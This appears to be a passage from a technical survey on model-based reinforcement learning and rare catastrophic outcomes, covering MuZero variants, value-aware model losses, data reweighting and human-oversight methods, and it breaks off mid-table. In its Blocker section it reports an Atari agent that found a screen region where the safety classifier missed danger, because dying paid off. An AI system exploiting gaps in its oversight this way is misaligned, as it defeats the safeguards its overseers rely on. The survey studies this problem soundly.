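The principle behind such models is value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model $\hat T$ is value equivalent to the true $T$, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

for every state, every policy $\pi$ and every value function $V$ in those sets. The model may be wrong about everything else. Enlarging the sets makes the condition stricter. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain that a version concerned only with long-run values guarantees optimal planning if it holds for all deterministic policies.

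Even in a random environment, a deterministic model can meet the condition for a given value function. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves this under continuity assumptions, and the ledge example shows why. A safe crossing returns 1 and a fall returns −9,999. If latent states vary continuously between the two, some latent state in between has a value of exactly −9, and the dynamics function can send every crossing there. No real crossing ends in that state, but the planner takes the detour, which it would not do if the model averaged heights. The theorem shows that a suitable dynamics function exists, but training may not find it.

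The falls still have to be in the data, since a log without any gives an average return of +1.

Scaling the value target can also distort the average. In *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), the version for the puzzle game 2048 compresses large value targets with a hyperbolic transformation, so the network learns the average of the compressed values. With a signed square root as a simple stand-in, a safe crossing becomes 1 and a fall becomes about −100. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.9, which converts back to +0.81, so the robot takes the shortcut. An engineer who expects rare, large losses should check the average on the original scale.

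### What a single value leaves out

A value of −9 could mean a certain loss of 9 units, or a shortcut that gains 1 unit but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fall that loses 10,000. Planning methods that limit the worst outcomes need to distinguish these cases. A single value is also hard to update. If a safety net reduces the loss from a fall to 500 units, a model that stores the fall probability $q = 0.001$ can immediately recompute the shortcut's value as +0.5, while MuZero needs new data. MuZero's latent states are also harder to inspect, although *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained a decoder alongside MuZero on five games to interpret them. With the decoder, playing strength rose slightly in the board games and varied in the Atari games.

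A planner that uses a deterministic model also cannot plan different actions for different outcomes. Suppose the robot can see, halfway along the ledge, whether the stone is loose, and can turn back without penalty. The best plan is to continue only if the stone is firm, which has an expected value of 0.999. A deterministic model has one latent state for the halfway point, so its planner cannot represent this plan and can only choose between always continuing (−9) and always turning back (0).

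### AvoidFuzzyBear

The error can also be optimistic. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) illustrates this with a small problem called AvoidFuzzyBear. The agent can stay home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0.

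Suppose the training data come from an agent that does the right thing in the forest 90 per cent of the time. A model that sees only the actions learns the average reward after "visit forest, hug". In 90 per cent of those cases the bear was a teddy, because the agent mostly hugged teddies:

$$P(\text{teddy} \mid \text{forest, hug}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

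| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay home | 0.6 |
| Visit the forest and respond to the bear | 0.5 |
| Visit the forest and hug whatever is there | 0.25 |
| Model's estimate for "visit forest, hug" | 0.85 |

The planner therefore goes to the forest. The model has correctly learned that hugging is associated with teddies in the recorded data, but choosing to hug does not change which bear the agent meets. The better the recorded agent behaved, the more optimistic the model becomes. When Rezende and colleagues trained policies inside such a model, the policies earned less than 0.6, while the model predicted more than 0.6.

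MuZero's tree search suffered less than an exhaustive search, which the paper attributes to four features. The predicted value just after "visit forest" is correct because it does not yet depend on the second action, so the search explores that branch less. The search also explores it less if the learned policy already favours staying home. Because the search averages values from the whole tree, the correct early value loses its influence only after many simulations. Adding chance nodes, which branch over random outcomes, makes the search shallower and more reliant on that early value. These features reduce the search's reliance on the faulty predictions, but the predictions remain in the model.

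The paper addresses this by giving the model a variable that lies between what the agent sees and what it does, such as the action it intended before random exploration. An intention to hug indicates a teddy, so the planner can choose a different action for each case. But the data must include actions that differ from the intention. If every robot in the log turned back on seeing a loose stone, all recorded crossings are safe and the model values "step out, continue" at +1. This value is nearly right for a robot that can see the stone but wrong by 10 units for one whose camera has failed. With the paper's exploration rate of 1 per cent and two available actions, a robot would continue over a loose stone only once in 200,000 crossings.

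### Afterstates, chance nodes and codes

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which models several possible outcomes of an action by splitting each transition in two. The action first leads deterministically to an afterstate, the situation after the move but before any chance event, such as a backgammon board before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state.

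The model represents each chance outcome with one code from a fixed codebook. During training, an encoder assigns a code to the recorded next observation, and another network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program selects an action with the usual formula, and chance nodes, where it samples a code from the predicted probabilities.

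In backgammon, the model used 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and played better than GNUbg Grandmaster, a program that searches several million positions per move. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) reports that the model averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, where a new tile appears at random after each move. Guei's program, which is given the game's rules, averaged 625,377.

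Neither game contains an event as rare as the fall. The rarest dice roll has a probability of 1 in 36. The rarest outcome in 2048 is a 4-tile appearing in a particular cell of a nearly empty board, which has a probability of about 1 in 150.

### An outcome of weight 0.001

The codebook in Stochastic MuZero's experiments had 32 codes, and five independent yes-or-no events have 32 combinations. If the ledge also has gusts of wind and shifting gravel, the fall may have to share a code with safe crossings. Suppose that code covers 1 crossing in 32. Falls then make up 3.2 per cent of the crossings it covers, and the code's average return is −319. The average over all codes is still −9, but the worst outcome in the planner's search is now −319 instead of −9,999, and the planner cannot plan a separate response to a fall.

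Sampling causes trouble even if the fall has its own code with exactly the right probability. Following the pseudocode, the first simulation to reach the afterstate contributes its learned value, which is −9 if training went well. Every later visit samples an outcome. If none is a fall, the average after $n$ visits is $1 - 10/n$:

| Visits to the shortcut's chance node | Chance of sampling no fall | Estimate without a fall | Estimate with one fall |
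|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | −1 | −2,001 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0 | −1,000 |
| 100 | 91% | +0.9 | −99 |
| 1,600 | 20% | +0.99 | −5.3 |

The estimate starts out correct and usually becomes less accurate. After more than ten visits without a fall, the shortcut looks better than the detour. The pseudocode sets 100 simulations per move for 2048 and 1,600 for backgammon, and only some of them would pass through any one chance node. A low prior probability for the shortcut delays the error because the search visits the shortcut less often.

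Weighting each code's value by its predicted probability, as Rezende and colleagues do at their chance nodes, is a better option for rare outcomes. Evaluating all 32 codes once would recover −9 exactly, without thousands of samples.

Later work has mainly reduced the number of simulations. Guei combined Stochastic MuZero with the Gumbel MuZero search method and trained it with only 3 simulations per move. The trained model averaged 394,645 points when tested with 50 simulations per move. Training with 16 or 50 simulations gave worse results, which Guei tentatively attributes to the game's randomness. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a related algorithm that still samples at its chance nodes, so the calculation above also applies.

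### Accuracy away from the model's own policy

Jinke He and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three deterministic tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout) and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. Errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew with longer sequences, even for the agent's own policy. They were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the better policies the same agent learned later.

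The researchers then removed the learned policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. With the learned model, this unguided search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. Restoring the guidance helped, partly because it kept the search near actions that the model predicted well.

A robot that has settled on the detour is therefore unlikely to plan to cross the ledge, whatever its model predicts there. But the guidance comes from the robot's past choices. If the robot favoured the shortcut because it had not yet fallen, the guidance steers the search onto the ledge. The three tasks have no random outcomes, so the study measures errors on unfamiliar actions and does not show how well the model averages over a rare fall.

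### Bias in value learning

Voelcker and colleagues also prove that MuZero's value learning is biased in random environments, even with a perfect stochastic model. The loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with a target computed from the recorded outcome. The sampled and recorded outcomes come from the same distribution but can differ. On the ledge, when the model samples a fall, the recorded crossing was safe 999 times in 1,000. The loss therefore pulls the value of having fallen towards −9 instead of −9,999, and the agent can no longer distinguish lying at the bottom from standing on the path.

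The bias grows with the variance of the value across outcomes, so rare catastrophes make it worse. Voelcker and colleagues added increasing levels of noise to the actions in a simulated humanoid running task. All the methods kept their performance with a little noise. At the highest level, the MuZero variant did no better than a baseline that ignored values when training its model. IterVAML, a related method that learns values from the model's own rollouts, lost less performance.

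Stochastic MuZero's training pseudocode uses the chance code of the recorded outcome instead of sampling one. This should avoid the mismatch as long as the codes distinguish falls from safe crossings, though Voelcker and colleagues argue that its value learning has a separate bias.

A follow-up, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), finds that the model-training part of these losses also goes wrong with stochastic models. In the ledge example, a deterministic model that always predicts the mean return of −9 has an average squared error of 99,900 against the recorded returns, which is the variance of the return. A model that samples falls at the right rate has an error of 199,800, because its own samples also vary. Training on single samples therefore favours the model that never produces a fall. The paper corrects the model loss by subtracting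 the extra variance. It offers a similar correction for MuZero's combined loss, but with a weaker guarantee, because that loss averages over the model's value predictions.

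## Reweighting and collecting rare or decision-critical transitions

Even when the log contains falls and the model can represent them, ordinary training gives a fall no more weight than any other transition. An engineer can change the weight of each recorded transition or collect more of the transitions that matter.

| Option | Transitions that gain influence | Main difficulty on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
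| Duplicate rare outcomes | recorded falls | the model overstates the risk unless someone corrects it |
| Weight by prediction error | whatever the model predicts badly | harmless randomness also causes errors |
| Weight by effect on value | those where a wrong prediction changes the expected return | the agent must already know how bad a fall is |
| Weight by the current policy's visits | those that resemble recent behaviour | a robot on the detour stops learning about the ledge |
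| Collect more data | those the agent goes out and produces | real falls do real damage |

### Copying the falls and correcting the odds

Suppose the engineer copies every recorded fall 100 times, or multiplies its loss by 100, which has the same effect on average. With a weight of $w$ on falls, the model learns the probability

$$q_w = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.999} \approx 0.091.$$

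The odds of a fall, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a safe crossing, have gone from 1/999 to 100/999. Dividing the learned odds by 100 therefore restores the true risk:

$$q = \frac{q_w}{q_w + w(1-q_w)} = 0.001.$$

If the network outputs the logarithm of the odds, the engineer corrects it by subtracting $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ after training. In a mixture with a separate component for falls, the engineer divides that component's weight by 100 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

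Raising the probability and then lowering it again is worthwhile because it strengthens the training signal. Understating the risk tenfold adds 0.0014 nats per crossing to the loss on the original data but 0.12 nats on the weighted data, so early stopping or regularisation is less likely to leave this error uncorrected. However, copying three falls 100 times adds no information, and a large network may memorise them.

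A planner that uses expected returns needs the correction. Without it, the shortcut appears to be worth $1 - 910 = -909$ units. The robot still correctly refuses this shortcut, but it would also refuse one that gained 500 units, whose true value is +490. A planner that rules out any action that could cause a fall doesn't need the correction. A planner that only compares the risks of single actions doesn't need it either, because the weighting doesn't change how those risks rank.

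The uncorrected model can rank plans incorrectly by risk when they involve several steps. Ten crossings with a 0.1 per cent risk of a fall each are safer than one crossing with a 1.5 per cent risk, but the model puts the chance of a fall at 61 per cent for the ten crossings and 60 per cent for the single crossing.

Whether a weight distorts the probabilities depends on what determines it. In general, a flexible model trained with weights $w(s,a,s')$ learns

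$$\hat T_w(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{w(s,a,s')\,T(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{x} w(s,a,x)\,T(x \mid s,a)}.$$

A weight that depends only on the state and action cancels, so an engineer can sample all ledge crossings, including safe ones, 100 times as often without any correction. Weighting can't fix an unsuitable output. If falls are weighted 100-fold, a model trained with squared error predicts that every crossing ends 0.91 metres below the path.

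Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018) met the same problem with a desirable rare event in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*. Their simulated two-joint arm earned a reward only if it passed through one region and then reached a goal. The state included a switch that flipped when the arm touched that region, at most once in a 40-step episode. They modelled the dynamics with a Gaussian process and also fitted its noise level, so the model could treat the flips as outliers with little loss of likelihood.

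Kaushik and colleagues kept rewarded and unrewarded episodes in separate buffers and capped the unrewarded buffer at the size of the rewarded one. Their full method, Multi-DEX, solved the task in under 100 trials, while an earlier model-based method still had a median reward of almost zero after 250. But Multi-DEX also searched for novel behaviour, and they did not test it without the balanced buffers, so the only support for the buffers is their reasoning about the model's fit. The switch is deterministic, so balancing the data does not bias the model's estimate of its probability. But if half of the stored ledge crossings were falls, a model of the ledge would learn $q = 0.5$.

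### Accurate models that plan badly

The underlying problem is that engineers train the model for accurate prediction but use it to obtain high returns. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, likelihood was only loosely related to reward, and the relation disappeared on data that covered the whole state space.

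They also took a cart model that gave the planner a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. Giving more weight to transitions near the best possible trajectory improved results on small datasets, but this requires knowing that trajectory beforehand.

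In a survey of 46 papers on remedies, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual justification for likelihood training. If a policy behaves like the one that collected the data, the model's error in predicting its return is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step and $\epsilon$ limits the model's average KL divergence from the true dynamics. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 10,000-unit penalty, a divergence of 0.006 nats allows an error of about 11 million units. The bound is very loose, but it shows how little a high likelihood guarantees when one step can be so costly.

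### Weighting errors by their effect on value

A planner uses the model to compute $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')]$. If it knows the reward $r$, the model can only cause an error through the expected value of the next state. Farahmand and colleagues therefore proposed in 2017 to train on that error directly:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

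In the ledge example, let $V$ include the reward for the crossing, so that it is 1 for a safe crossing and −9,999 for a fall. The difference inside the square is then $10{,}000\,(q-p)$.

| Model's probability of a fall, $q$ | Extra likelihood loss (nats) | Error in expected value (units) | Value-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/500 | 0.0003 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/1,000 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2,000 | 0.0002 | 5 | 25 |
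| 1/10,000 | 0.0014 | 9 | 81 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.006 | 9.99 | 99.8 |

Nearly omitting the fall lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.006 nats but changes the value by about 10 units. Suppose a pebble beside the path rolls left or right with equal probability, and the model gives "left" a probability of 90 per cent. That mistake lowers the log-likelihood by 0.51 nats, over 80 times as much as nearly omitting the fall. The value-aware loss does not penalise it because the pebble has no effect on the return.

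The value-aware loss still needs a lot of data. Returns from single crossings have a standard deviation of 316 units, so the average of 1,000 crossings has a standard error of 10 units, as large as the error from leaving out the fall.

A more basic problem is that the loss needs a value function, which the agent is still learning, often from the model itself. If the agent's current estimate for the bottom of the drop is −4, leaving out the fall changes the expected value by only 0.005. The loss then barely penalizes the model for omitting falls, and if the rollouts contain no falls, the agent may never learn how bad they are.

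*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) also found that a neural network model can achieve a low value-aware loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right estimated value. When the agent updates its value function, that state's value changes, and the model may not recover. In a pendulum test, a small network fitted the first value function well and then rapidly diverged.

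Their remedy, VaGraM, uses the value function only at recorded next states. For a small prediction error, the change in value is roughly the slope of $V$ multiplied by the error. VaGraM applies this to each state variable $j$ separately:

$$\sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}\bigg|_{s'_i}\right)^2 \big(\hat s'_{i,j} - s'_{i,j}\big)^2.$$

This is squared error that gives more weight to the variables the value is most sensitive to. Unlike the original loss, it penalises predictions far from the recorded state as long as the slopes are not zero.

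On Hopper, the one-legged robot, VaGraM and likelihood training did equally well with full-sized networks. With two layers of 64 neurons instead of four layers of 200, VaGraM kept nearly all its performance, but the robot could not stay upright with likelihood training. VaGraM also did better when the state included 15 irrelevant variables, though both methods failed with 20.

These results support value weighting when the model is too small to learn everything. VaGraM assumes small prediction errors and little randomness, and the ledge violates both assumptions. If any landing more than 2 metres down incurs a penalty of 10,000 units, the true value function is flat with respect to height both at the path and at the bottom, so the loss gives no weight to errors in the robot's height.

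### Weighting by the current policy's visits

Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, concentrate the model on transitions that the current policy is likely to meet. Let $d$ be the distribution of transitions when the policy runs in the real environment, and $\hat d$ the distribution when it runs in the model. They prove that

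$$\log J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat d}[\log R] - D_f(\hat d \,\|\, d) + \text{constant},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $D_f$ measures the difference between the two distributions. Training the policy raises the first term, and training the model reduces the second.

In practice, the method trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's recent transitions from the rest of the replay buffer. A learned relevance function combines the classifier's output with the relevance of later transitions, and its value weights each transition in ordinary likelihood training. The method therefore doesn't need to estimate the task's value function.

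Ma and colleagues tested it within MBPO on five simulated robots, with four runs on each. It did best overall on four of them and scored at least 60 per cent higher than plain MBPO on the humanoid. In the same comparison, the original VaGraM did poorly on every robot except the four-legged ant, and a version with mixture networks failed even on Hopper. Ma and colleagues suggest that value gradients are sensitive to the type of dynamics model, so VaGraM's earlier success may not carry over to other set-ups.

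For rare hazards, occupancy matching has drawbacks that these deterministic tasks would not reveal. The bound contains the logarithm of the reward, so it does not apply directly to a penalty of −10,000. The method also represents the current policy by the agent's last 1,000 transitions, which might well include no falls even if all of them were crossings. The classifier receives the endpoint of each transition as input, so it could learn to label falls as old data, and the resulting weights would push $q$ below 0.001. Once the robot switches to the detour, all ledge data lose weight, and the model may stop predicting the falls that made the shortcut a bad choice.

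### Prediction error, noise and PROWL

Weighting by prediction error requires neither a value function nor a list of hazards. But a model makes errors both where it has more to learn and where the outcome is random. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 nats per roll of the pebble, compared with 0.008 nats per ledge crossing. If training samples situations in proportion to their average loss, it will still sample the pebble almost 90 times as often as the ledge, even though the model has nothing left to learn from the pebble.

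Weighting transitions by error also distorts the predicted risk on the ledge, because the model's loss is higher for a fall than for a safe crossing. If each crossing's weight equals its current loss, $q$ settles at about 0.052 instead of 0.001. An engineer can correct the odds as before, but only with a record of the weights, which change throughout training.

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction error to decide which data to collect. Its world model, a 1.3-billion-parameter video model, first learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft. A second program, the adversary, then plays the real game and earns more reward the worse the model predicts the results of its actions. The model trains on an even mix of human recordings and a buffer of up to 256 high-priority trajectories.

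The adversary is also penalised for departing from the behaviour of a policy pretrained for the game. When the penalty was weak, the adversary learned to swing the camera around rapidly, which produced large prediction errors but taught the model little of use. Stronger penalties prevented this behaviour. Güzel and colleagues conclude that "prediction error alone is not a sufficient training signal".

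The buffer can also keep replaying trajectories that the model can never predict. A trajectory keeps its priority until the model's error on it falls, and the error on a random outcome stays high.

The comparison included a baseline with the same amount of extra training, but on gameplay from the frozen pretrained policy. On 300 clips from three unseen tasks, the average error in predicted motion was:

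| Model | All clips | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 28.2 | 37.1 |
| Extra training on ordinary gameplay | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| PROWL | 24.6 | 29.4 |

About 70 per cent of the improvement therefore came from extra training on ordinary gameplay rather than from the search for failures. The search helped more on 27 action combinations absent from both the human recordings and the baseline's data. On these, PROWL's motion error was 9.1 per cent lower than the baseline's. The study trained each configuration only once and did not test planning.

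PROWL is better suited to rarely visited states than to unlikely outcomes. An adversary on the ledge would encounter a large error only once in 1,000 crossings, so its average reward for going there would barely rise.

### MMBench2 and the coverage claim

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such failures are primarily a matter of data coverage. They use "hallucination" for a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with actions, rewards and live simulators. They trained a 350-million-parameter model based on Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and found three kinds of hallucination:

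- Perceptual hallucination occurs before any prediction. The tokenizer may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data.
- Action-marginalised hallucination means that the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- Scene-diverging hallucination consists of implausible events during a rollout, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26 per cent of the data, and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7 per cent. Coverage-aware sampling draws from every task equally often. Hansen and Wang found this more effective than reweighting the loss. Further training with this sampling improved the image accuracy of rollouts by 0.88 decibels over the original model. When only the tokenizer used the new sampling and the dynamics model had the same extra training with the old sampling, the gain was 0.42 decibels. The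 new sampling for the dynamics model therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from the extra training.

If the model can tell the tasks apart, the weight depends only on the situation, so this sampling needs no odds correction. For the same reason, it doesn't change the rate of falls, which stays at 1 in 1,000 crossings.

Hansen and Wang then adapted the model to the ten unseen tasks with 50 trajectories per task. In the "curiosity" version, a planner sought out situations where the tokenizer could not consistently decode and re-encode the model's predictions. Rollout accuracy in the table is relative to repeating the last frame.

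| Data for adaptation | Rollout accuracy (dB) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these data | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity came within about 10 per cent of the expert and human data, and collecting it required neither. The table also shows a clear objective mismatch. Data from random actions improved rollouts by 15 decibels but lowered the planning score. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the data, which may explain part of the drop. The scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

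The gains from new data support the coverage claim, as do maps of four tasks that show errors concentrated in rarely visited regions. A test across the 200 training tasks is less favourable. It scored several measures on how well they identify the tasks where the model fails, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The number of frames per task, a crude measure of coverage, scored 0.596 for ignored actions and 0.534 for diverging rollouts. Distance to the nearest examples did better, at 0.814 and 0.731. But the amount of motion in the scene, which is not a measure of coverage, scored 0.803 and 0.927.

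Hansen and Wang's own warning signals scored up to 0.887 and 0.939, but Hansen and Wang divide each signal by scene motion, so for diverging rollouts the signals add almost nothing to motion alone. The definition of failure may contribute to this, because a rollout counts as diverging if it is no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that poor coverage is one important cause of hallucination and that better data often help. The study trained its world model at only one size, so its results don't rule out architecture as another cause. Even with good coverage, an unsuitable loss or output can keep a model from learning a rare outcome.

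Fifty trajectories are enough to learn what an unfamiliar task looks like, but there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 crossings of the ledge will include no fall. Being fairly sure of recording one would take about 3,000 crossings, and the real falls among them would cause a loss of about 30,000 units. Some events are too destructive to collect even once.

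## Modelling catastrophes the agent must never experience

If a single fall would destroy the robot, the model has to predict falls even though the robot's own experience must never include one. Knowledge of falls must therefore come from outside the robot's log. The model has to represent what happens when a stone gives way, how bad the result is and how often it occurs, and most outside sources supply only part of this.

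### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, in which a person judges imagined trajectories before the agent acts on its own. The method first trains a dynamics model on recorded trajectories, which in these experiments came mostly from random exploration. It then searches for a trajectory $\tau$ worth asking about by maximising

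$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the model. $J$ is one of four measures: disagreement among several reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or distance from trajectories the person has already labelled. High predicted reward brings up behaviour that the reward models may wrongly rate as good, and low predicted reward brings up possible dangers. The person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models train on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent then plans with the learned dynamics and rewards.

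In one test, the agent trained in one corner of a square map, with a trap near the opposite corner, and then had to start from the trap's corner. A program gave the feedback in place of a person. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on trajectories the agent had carried out learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

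Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero in this test, so the trajectory did not have to follow the learned dynamics. The search could place the agent at any coordinates and query them, which let it find a trap the agent had never visited without the dynamics model having to predict it. This is harder when states are images rather than pairs of coordinates. In a car-racing game, the best results came from trajectories that did follow the learned dynamics, and such trajectories can't be relied on to show a hazard missing from the model's training data.

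Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may visit unsafe states while collecting data for the dynamics model. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the random exploration with careful human exploration. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total moving around a simulated arena with open edges, trying not to fall off. A network learned from these recordings to predict the agent's camera view. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a reward curve for each. They were told to drop the curve to its minimum as soon as the agent came close to an edge.

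The resulting agent ate an average of two of the three apples in the arena. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent without a world model, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes. The standard agent ate all three apples, but had to fall more than 900 times to learn to stay on the platform.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the dynamics model and collected new reward curves. The agent's safety did not change significantly. It could avoid falls even though its model had not been trained on any, because the contractors had penalised being near the edge, which the safe recordings showed.

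A person could protect the robot on the ledge in the same way, by marking the whole ledge as bad. The penalty need not be accurate, because the average loss from falls is 10 units per crossing and any penalty above 1 unit sends the robot on the detour. But the robot would also give up the 999 safe crossings in every 1,000, and a person who doesn't know that stones come loose would have no reason to mark the ledge.

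### Blocking dangerous actions

A person can also watch the agent in the real environment and stop it before a catastrophe. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched agents learn Atari games for about four and a half hours, replacing each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalising the agent. A classifier trained on these decisions, called the Blocker, then took over.

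The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen simple catastrophes. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version had seemed to work until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a place at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The agent had an incentive to get past the Blocker because dying at the right moment let it replay an easy level for more points.

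Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such a careful agent would have required 110 days of labelling. On the ledge, if one crossing in 1,000 has a visibly loose stone, collecting 120 examples takes about 120,000 crossings, or 2,000 hours at a minute each.

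The log also doesn't show what would have happened if no one had stopped the robot from stepping on a loose stone. It is enough to train a classifier of forbidden actions, but not to teach a world model about falls. If the log pairs the robot's proposed action with the result of the safe replacement, the model wrongly learns that stepping on a loose stone leaves the robot standing. An engineer should therefore log the proposed action, the executed action and the intervention separately.

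The method also assumes that the overseer can see the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, which excludes, for example, a fall caused by a hidden crack. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), later methods of this kind still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to make those decisions and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

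### Practising where failure is cheap

The agent can experience catastrophes in a place where they do no damage. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, introduced CARL, which trains a PETS ensemble in many practice environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of a car. The ensemble also learns to predict catastrophic states, which someone must label during practice. In the new environment, the planner chooses the action sequence $A$ with the highest

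$$R(A) - \lambda\, g(A).$$

Here $R(A)$ is the average predicted return, and $g(A)$ is the share of ensemble members whose predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold $\beta$, summed over the planned steps. A second version needs no safety labels and scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted returns.

In a simulated driving task, the practice cars were at most 0.1 units wide and the hardest test car was 0.2. Only the version with safety labels learned to turn the corner with the 0.2-unit car. It also touched the road boundary much less often than the other methods, which did so in nearly every episode. On a running robot with a disabled joint, the version with labels scored about 1,400, ordinary planning with the same kind of model scored nearly 1,200, and the version without labels scored 750. Pessimism about reward therefore did not make up for the lack of information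 about which states were dangerous.

Caution could not make up for a large difference between the training and test environments. When the balancing pole was about twice as long as any used in training, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL mostly delayed the failure.

The threshold can remove the risk of a rare outcome from the score. If every ensemble member correctly gives the ledge a fall probability of 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $g(A)$ is zero. Adding up the probabilities instead would preserve the risk, and with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the risk of a fall would lower the shortcut's score by 10. The practice environment also determines how often the model expects falls. If one stone in ten is loose on a padded practice ledge and fewer are loose on the real one, the model will overstate the real risk until an engineer corrects the probabilities.

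### Other drivers' accidents and simulated bad driving

Accidents that have already happened to others provide evidence without further harm. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that ordinary driving logs are not enough because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. A model trained on these logs therefore learns what follows a dangerous situation mostly from cases that ended safely. The paper reports that existing models predict poorly how collisions unfold, and it presents a model trained on real accident videos alongside routine driving.

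Accident videos show what a crash looks like, but not how many safe trips took place for each crash. The engineer has to get the crash rate from another source, such as accident statistics that include the distance driven. Training a model to respond to actions also requires data on what the driver did, which the videos show only indirectly.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving simulator to supply the bad driving missing from human data. Its video model trains on about 4 million clips from online driving videos, 85,000 clips with precisely recorded actions, and 88,000 clips from the simulator CARLA (only about 2 per cent of the total). A competent program drives in some of the simulated clips, and in others the steering and speed are random, which produces mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

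Yang and colleagues tested the model on 540 samples of Waymo driving data that it had not trained on. The scores measure how far the motion in the predicted video departs from the intended path, so lower is better.

| Model | No action given | Human driver's action given |
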